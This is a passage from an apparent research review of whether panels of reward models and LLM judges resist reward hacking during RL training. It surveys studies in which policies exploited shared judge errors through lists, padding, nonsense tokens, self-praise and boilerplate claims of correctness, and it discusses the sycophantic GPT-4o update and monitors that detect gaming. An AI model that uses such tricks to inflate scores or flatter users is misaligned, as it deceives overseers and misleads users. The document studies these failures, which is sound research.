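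However, scorers can give correlated scores without making correlated errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) points out that better answers tend to be better in several ways at once, such as correctness and helpfulness. Even two perfect scorers would therefore give correlated scores. To find the correlation between errors, a developer has to subtract the true value of each quality from its score, which requires a trustworthy label for each quality.

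Human labels may not separate the qualities well either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that correctness ratings in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, correlate at 0.94 with overall helpfulness ratings. One possible reason is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences their rating of another. A correctness scorer and a helpfulness scorer trained on these labels would learn almost the same thing, including many of the raters' mistakes.

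A reward model can give a quality its own score and still measure that quality poorly. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an Nvidia reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. The correctness score clearly distinguished good answers from bad ones only on safety questions. It did not detect subtle errors in math and code.

Even if their errors were fully independent, specialist scorers would benefit less than an ensemble does, because only one specialist checks each quality. If the factuality scorer misses 10% of fabricated citations, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 attempts gets past it, even if the safety scorer's errors are fully independent of its own.

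Independence matters more when a trick should raise one score and lower another. Suppose a helpfulness scorer gives a high score to one in ten confident but false answers, and a factuality scorer also misses one false answer in ten. If their errors are independent, the factuality scorer catches 90% of the false answers that the helpfulness scorer rates highly. If the errors share the common cause from the opening example, it catches only 47%. Both scorers respond to the confident tone, so the false answers most likely to gain helpfulness points are also the most likely to avoid losing factuality points.

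Specialists may well err more independently than nine copies of the same judge, and the harmlessness result suggests that some do. But none of these studies measures how often separately built factuality, safety and helpfulness scorers err on the same answers. A developer who relies on premise 4 would have to measure this for the scorers they use.

### What different models, data and tools could add

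Using models from more developers has had disappointing results. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

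Rao and Callison-Burch tested a different kind of judge, called a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They compared one decision model, Jev, with three ordinary language-model judges on several sets of human-rated work, including essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Pooling the verdicts of several judges did not reliably beat the most accurate judge alone.

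Part of this overlap may reflect disagreement among people. Where several people had rated the same work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. On learner essays, the language models also misjudged every case that the Decider got confidently wrong, and they erred in the same direction. They gave the same wrong rating as the Decider no more often than chance would predict, but more than half of their ratings were even further below the correct level. A low rate of repeated answers therefore doesn't show that judges fail on different cases.

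Combining different scorers helps most when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42, with three samples from the single best model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.80. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. But when Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the majority vote on a hard test was 10 points worse on average than the best model in the group, because weaker models outvoted it.

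Training scorers on different data could help if the data contain different mistakes. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs will probably both learn the raters' preference for longer answers, even if the underlying models differ. A second scorer could learn something else from another group's ratings, or from labels that name a specific fault. People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' mistakes do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth about 4 to 6 independent votes on the three sentence datasets, although the comparison favors people because their own majority defines the correct answer.

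Tools offer a more direct way to bring in new information. A judge working from memory and a judge reading search results can both be wrong about where Marie Curie taught, but for different reasons. Running a program can expose a bug that every model reading the code would miss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. Tools can still create shared errors, since two factuality scorers that use the same search engine will both miss a document it doesn't find.

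Whatever mix a developer chooses, the most useful number is how often all the relevant scorers pass an answer known to be bad. Counting these cases directly avoids the assumptions in the correlation formulas but takes a large sample. If none of 300 bad answers passes all the relevant scorers, the true rate could still be about 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, at least one of 64 bad candidates would pass them all 47% of the time. The sample should include some answers that a policy found while training against these scorers, because ordinary bad answers may not contain the mistakes that optimization would exploit.

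## What happens when a model is trained against several scorers

Since 2023, researchers have trained policies against several scorers at once to see how often the policies learn to exploit errors that the scorers share. Most used ensembles rather than sets of specialized scorers.

### Two early studies with different results

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and chose between pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The team trained five smaller reward models on these choices. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the choices at random to imitate disagreement between people. The five models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer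 and the order of the examples.

Coste and colleagues merged the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$r = \bar{s} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(s_j - \bar{s})^2$$

A made-up example with $\lambda = 0.5$ shows how the rules differ.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
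| Fools one scorer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the scores ranks the answer that fools one scorer above the sound answer, but the other two rules do not. None of the three rules helps against the answer that fools all five scorers.

With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules gave higher gold scores than a single scorer, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean let the gold score start to fall, and only when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced gaming without eliminating it. Adding a light KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented gaming with almost no loss of performance. A single scorer needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement.

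Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year. They pretrained T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helping users in conversation, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, and those for the third learned from examples labeled by whether one text supports another.

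On ordinary held-out data, the 25 scorers for each task were almost equally accurate. But two scorers with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, and reinforcement learning made scorers disagree more. An ensemble should help when scorers are similarly accurate but disagree, and it did. The table shows results for the largest scorers on Reddit summaries, using best-of-$n$ selection.

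| Scorers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The ensemble of scorers with different pretraining lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single scorer. It also resisted gaming best in reinforcement learning, where quality fell only with the smallest scorers.

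A larger reward model trained on the same human labels judged these comparisons, so it may have shared the scorers' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those labels. Its ratings favored ensembles too, but they showed more gaming in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's ratings did.

### Tricks that every scorer rewarded

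Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns the policies had learned. After training for helpfulness against an ensemble of scorers with different pretraining, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Three of the five scorers produced the same pattern when used alone.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, and a measure of copying from the original post doubled too. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. In the news task, training for factuality made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. The phrase "several people were injured" is less likely to contradict the article than "14 people were injured."

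The disagreement penalty can't prevent these habits, because the scorers all score them similarly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that scorers in an ensemble tend to give different scores to borderline answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers differ greatly from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward such answers.

The factuality results are the most relevant to specialist scorers. Ensembles helped least on this task, and varying the scorers' pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that a narrow goal lets every policy find the same easy strategy, which here was writing less. A panel that combines factuality and summary-quality scorers might do better, since the summary-quality scorers encouraged length while the factuality scorers discouraged it. But the two effects appeared in separate tasks, and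 the study did not train a policy on both scores.

### Why the two studies disagreed

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. In the work of Coste and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so its preferences were correct by definition. If it scored lists higher, lists counted as better writing, and the scorers couldn't learn a mistaken preference from it. Randomly flipping some labels added errors, but those errors didn't favor any particular style.

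Human labels can contain preferences that mislead all the scorers in the same way. The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that an ensemble keeps these shared errors and removes only random ones. The errors in the synthetic experiment were mostly random.

Coste and colleagues used scorers with the same pretraining, the type of ensemble that did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, so greater variety among the scorers can't explain the difference in results. Their methods of measurement also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence before measuring it, while Coste and colleagues measured during training. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the text itself and found habits, some of which a rising gold score might have hidden.

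The two studies found that several scorers usually beat one, but later work suggests that a better single scorer can do about as well. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several internal experts, then averaged the experts' weights into one ordinary network. In reinforcement learning with a small policy, the better versions of this model generally produced higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models, whether the ensemble used the mean, the minimum or the disagreement penalty. The gold score still declined after its peak. Because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the scorers, the comparison probably misses some errors they share.

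### Four evaluators, and a few known answers

Scorers from different developers should have more varied errors than copies of one model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a solution, and an evaluator answered "Is the answer correct?" without seeing the true answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes".

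At first the policy evaluated its own work. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained on the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and repeated their final answers, or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators whose weights stayed fixed: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became

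$$r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that evaluator $j$ gave to "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

The merging rule makes this result more informative. Averaging logarithms ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so one very low probability sharply lowers the reward. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the geometric mean, which this reward uses, is only 0.29. The collapse therefore suggests that very low probabilities had become rare. The evaluators were small by current standards, and stronger ones might have given low probabilities more often.

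Giving the evaluator a small number of known answers worked much better. When it saw the correct answers to a random 10% of the training problems before giving its verdicts, accuracy stayed stable. With known answers for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. Rentschler and Roberts apparently tried this with the policy evaluating itself, without the other three models, so the result shows what a few trusted checks can add to one weak evaluator.

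They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The size of the penalty may also matter. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a wrong answer that uses the trick and 0.95 for an honest correct answer. The trick then gains $\log(0.99/0.95) \approx 0.04$. If the evaluator is given the true answer and the probability for the wrong one falls to 0.01, the trick loses $\log(0.95/0.01) \approx 4.6$. With known answers on 1% of problems, the trick gains 0.041 and loses 0.046 when averaged over all problems, so it scores worse overall than an honest correct answer. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these rare large losses keep their full weight.

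Every GSM8K problem has a correct answer, so providing the answers to 1% of them was easy. A developer training a policy to give sympathetic advice would have to decide what to use in place of correct answers.

### Measuring the gap with an independent judge

When no exact answer exists, researchers can compare the training judge with a stronger judge not used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and one language model checked which criteria an answer met. This training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

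The team used three strong models from different companies as reference judges, for measurement only: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three reference judges rejected. If the policy gained credit for criteria worth 20 points and all three reference judges rejected criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate would be 65%.

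| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with reference judges on the original model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising, but most of the late gains were false. On HealthBench, whose medical rubrics were not part of training, the policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about as much as the smallest one did.

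These figures are conservative in one respect, because a false credit counts only if all three reference judges reject it. The judges can still share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the judges agreed with medical and science experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. The judges may not have failed on the same answers, but the similarity is a reason to doubt that adding the second judge would cover all of the first one's weaknesses.

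Running three strong judges throughout training is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. It tracked the reference judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and gave a stopping time within 100 steps of theirs in every run.

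Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a similar test with questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, both graded the current policy. Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points after its peak.

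A judge that is always 10 points too strict would lower its whole curve without changing its shape, so constant strictness can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Claude's errors might have changed as the policy's style changed, but the answers do seem to have become worse. They came to consist largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in the science run every answer reached the maximum length.

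### Better judges with the wrong criteria

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one reduces false credit, but the policy can still exploit what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three reference judges compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

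The judges' ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes. Most of the rubric points went to things an answer should contain, and the share of those criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria about errors or unwanted content, the share met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they didn't train with a more balanced rubric.

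Three capable judges from three companies thus favored the worse answers when they followed the same incomplete instructions. This violates premise 2, that every quality that matters has a scorer. Fixing this requires a scorer or criterion for the missing quality, not more judges for the existing criteria.

### Adding a biased scorer to a sound one

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time. Their reward was

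$$r = s + 0.5\,b,$$

where $s$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The same model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as both judges, and the policy was Qwen3-4B.

The policy gamed the reward in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The sound score remained in the reward throughout, and it may have delayed the policy from collecting the bonus but didn't prevent it. The team calculated an odds ratio from answers in the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

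| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step when gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that tended to accompany bad answers took longer to spread. This fits premise 1, that a trick which raises one score should lower another, but here the conflict delayed gaming without preventing it. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and a bonus for blessings is far cruder than a real safety or factuality scorer.

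Gaming also lowered scores on HealthBench, a test not used in training. The original model scored 42.8, the policy trained without an added bias scored 47.4, and the self-praising one scored 36.1. But among the policies trained to follow instructions, the self-praising one did better on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare answers to general questions. It scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the same tricks raise scores from Arena-Hard's judge. If so, testing a policy with an outside judge can fail to reveal gaming.

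The team also built an agent to detect gaming from the training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate parts of the reward. Its best version compared early answers with late ones and estimated the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

### Changing which criteria count

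A policy trained against a fixed reward has as long as it needs to learn one exploit. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

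| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The peaks are similar, so the main benefit is a smaller decline afterwards. Even with half the criteria ignored, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 for ordinary training. The advantage lasted through two passes over the training data, but each condition was run only once.

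Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method for much the same reason that shared errors weaken an ensemble. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and ignoring each group as a unit raises that chance to 50%. In training, grouping further improved Claude's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

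POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most, had the opposite effect. Its late average in medicine was 27.0%, below that of ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrated the reward on criteria the policy was already learning to game. Yuan and colleagues used adaptive weights successfully to recover accuracy on math problems, but in that case an exact checker supplied the accuracy score.

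A developer could apply the same idea to a panel by varying which scorers count at each step. That would be riskier with only three scorers, since ignoring the safety scorer, even briefly, would let dangerous answers earn full reward.

### Which mistakes a policy finds first

Some flaws in a judge never matter because the policy never stumbles on them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which ones will. They studied judges that compare a math answer with the correct one but can accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern they calculated its exposure:

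$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of answers that contain the pattern, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts on 60% of problems has an exposure of about 3.1.

The small policy almost never produced such patterns on its own, so the team added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. They ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92 within 300 steps.

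A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of a standard set of answers correctly and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. The policy gamed the judges only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

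Lyu and colleagues tested one judge at a time, but their formula gives some idea of what a panel could achieve. Suppose an answer needs approval from two judges, and the second accepts the pattern on 30% of problems.

| Second judge | Both accept | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (first judge alone) | 3.1 |
| Errors independent of the first judge's | 18% | 0.9 |
| Accepts the pattern only where the first does | 30% | 1.5 |

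Both panels would bring the pattern's exposure below the lowest level at which a policy exploited any pattern in these runs. But this might only delay gaming, because the time before it began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. At an exposure of 0.9, gaming would take about 3.3 times as long to begin as with one judge. If the second judge accepted everything the first did, there would be no delay. Exposure also predicts only the first pattern a policy exploits. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

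### The comparison that is still missing

Most of these experiments use scorers that rate the same quality, or a single judge that applies many criteria. They show that optimization exploits shared errors and that a reward can keep rising long after quality has peaked. They provide much less evidence about separate scorers for factuality, safety and helpfulness, which might have fewer errors in common.

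Yao and colleagues came closest to an experiment that adds specialist scorers one at a time and uses a separate judge to check for gaming. They added a score for naming objects in an image, which raised the smallest policy's gaming rate by 6.1 points when the data included ambiguous cases and by 2.2 points when it didn't. But that score relied on simple word matching, so the result is only weak evidence that adding a competent specialist scorer would increase gaming.

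Older experiments cover only part of the question. Wu and colleagues compared separate scores with a single preference score but had no safety scorer, and OpenAI's safe-completion training had no factuality scorer.

A short search of papers posted since mid-2025 found no experiment that trained one policy against a panel of factuality, safety and helpfulness scorers and another against a single scorer, with equal optimization and an independent measure of quality, though one may exist. A fair experiment would start both policies from the same model, give both sets of scorers the same training data and compute, and compare the policies after they had drifted equally far from that model. People, or exact checks where possible, would rate all three qualities at regular intervals until well after one of the policies began to decline.

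It would also need a third policy, trained against three general scorers that each rate overall quality. If this ensemble resisted gaming as well as the specialized panel did, the benefit would come from having more scorers. The panel would have to resist it clearly better to show that specialization itself helps.

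## Whether separate scores make faults easier to find

A panel of scorers could be worth having even if it is no harder to game than a single scorer, because it might make gaming easier to notice and repair. The developers of Collaborative Reward Modeling claim a benefit of this kind but did not test it. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers record each score separately during training.
2. Each score measures the quality it is named after.
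3. Any fault in the policy's answers lowers at least one score.
4. Developers can repair or replace the scorer responsible without disturbing the others.

The first step costs almost nothing, since a panel has to compute the separate scores anyway. The other three are harder to satisfy.

### Reading a training log

Suppose training on the sum of three scores produces this made-up log:

| Step | Factuality | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
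|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 2.33 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 2.41 |
| 600 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 2.45 |

An engineer who saw only the last column would think training was going well. The other columns show that helpfulness and safety together gained 0.43 points, which outweighed a loss of 0.18 in factuality. This also happens in real training runs. In the math experiment by Yuan, Fan and colleagues, the reward rose while accuracy collapsed.

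The engineer still doesn't know why factuality fell. Several explanations fit the log:

- The policy invents more details, and the helpfulness scorer rewards them.
- The policy makes more claims per answer, and the additional ones are less reliable.
- The policy makes more claims that are true but obscure, and the factuality scorer can't find evidence for them.
- A company updated the model behind the factuality scorer during the run.

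Rescoring the saved answers from step 0 would test the last explanation. If they now get 0.65 instead of 0.80, the scorer has changed. To tell the other explanations apart, people have to check claims from early and late answers by hand. The separate scores help them choose which answers to read, starting with those that score high on helpfulness and low on factuality.

If the first explanation is right, the factuality scorer is working properly, and the engineer should repair the helpfulness scorer, whose score was rising, or give factuality more weight. A falling score can therefore show which quality suffered without showing which scorer is at fault.

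Averages also don't show whether the same answers fail more than one check. Suppose the factuality and safety scorers each pass 80% of answers. The same 20% might fail both checks, or 20% might fail one check and a different 20% the other, in which case 40% of answers have a fault. The averages are the same either way, so developers need to save every score for each answer to tell the two cases apart.

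If all three scores rise, the answers may have improved. The policy may also have found a trick that all three scorers reward, or it may be sacrificing a quality that none of them measures. The scores alone can't show which of these happened, because scorers that share an error can agree perfectly. Someone has to read the answers or compare them with a trusted check.

The monitoring agent built by Wang, Hao and colleagues showed that careful reading can also reveal gaming without separate scores. Timing matters too, since the accuracy of Verma's search agent began to fall well before step 1302, where Verma placed the split.

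### When one impression colors every score

A score labelled "factuality" may partly measure something else. One reason is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. A language-model judge might give a fluent, well-organized answer a higher factuality score than its claims deserve because the answer makes a good general impression.

A simple model shows how this can hide a fault. Let $q$ be the true factuality of an answer, $g$ the judge's general impression of it, and $h$ the strength of the halo effect:

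$$s = (1-h)\,q + h\,g$$

Suppose training lowers factuality by 0.10 but makes the answers more polished, so the general impression improves by 0.20. The factuality score then changes as follows:

| Strength of the halo effect | Change in the factuality score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 |

Once $h$ exceeds one third, the score rises as factuality falls. Gaming makes it more likely that $h$ is above one third while factuality is low, because a policy that has learned to impress its judges improves $g$ without improving $q$.

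*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign of the problem in language models. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared models' answers with a baseline model's. Each judge gave an overall preference and one for each of five criteria. The table shows how closely the scores for each criterion tracked the overall scores.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
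|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlations alone don't show whether style determined the overall verdict or the overall impression determined the style score, so Feuer and colleagues edited one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's overall score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Style therefore had a large effect on that judge. All these judges are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

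*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the most careful measurement of halo in these judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, then had twelve models from four companies score 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so the five scores would correlate even without a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay, the judge and the competency, and measured how strongly the prediction errors for different competencies correlated. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

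The planned comparison with trained human raters suggested that the judges might be worse than people, but the two groups rated different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges rate two sets of English essays on the same traits that people had rated. On the first set, the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges, and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37 for the judges, and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. No judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question open, partly because the human figures changed a great deal with the method of calculation.

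Even if judges are no worse than people, their scores are not separate measurements. The audit doesn't show how large a drop in one quality the halo could hide, because its correlations are not the same as $h$ in the simple model.

### Judges that mean different things by "safe"

Labels can also fail because judges define a quality differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 356 responses from GPT-4o-mini. Most responses gave advice or made decisions in areas such as credit, visas and hiring. The rest dealt with more obvious dangers, such as violence and crime.

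The table shows how often two judges agreed on the English responses. The numbers in brackets are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Helpfulness | 90% (0.19) | 90% (0.78) |
| Refusal | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Warnings | 82% (0.13) | 81% (0.52) |
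| Explanation | 77% (0.54) | 77% (0.52) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% (0.19) | 54% (0.03) |

An agreement rate of 74% can tell us little when most judges give nearly every response the same label. Suppose five judges call every response safe and a sixth calls 80% of them unsafe. Pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time on average, though no two would ever agree that a response is unsafe. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice here as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated areas, while the other judges mostly marked it as safe.

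A developer who replaced one of those judges with Haiku would therefore see the safety score fall sharply on the same answers. The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was right. Either way, "safety" in a training log has no fixed meaning until the developer writes down what counts as unsafe advice and checks that the judge applies that definition.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. In several cases, the judge's comments on helpfulness or warnings mentioned a safety violation, but it still labelled the response safe. In another, it labelled a response safe in English but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, though the English version lacked them too. An engineer who watched only the safety score would have missed these faults, even though some of them appeared in the judge's comments.

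### Asking about one criterion at a time

A common remedy for the halo effect is to send the judge a separate request for each criterion. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges. The median correlation left after accounting for essay quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This test was not part of the original plan, but the improvement is large and the method is easy to use.

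Asking for each score in a separate request doesn't give the judge any new information. It reads the same polished answer each time, and the polish can still influence its scores. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language-model judges with separate and combined requests, and their main conclusions held both ways, including that the judges tended to repeat one another's errors. They also note that separate requests raise the cost much less than they raise the number of requests. Developers can therefore afford separate requests fairly easily, but they shouldn't expect one judge to give several independent judgments.

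### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving several reward signals is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

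OpenAI believes that this and other changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary scorer:

| Answer | Primary score | User feedback score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The primary scorer still scores the frank answer higher, but the flattering answer now gets a higher total reward. As the policy switches from frank to flattering answers, its average primary score falls by 0.2. In principle, engineers who recorded the two scores separately could notice this drop.

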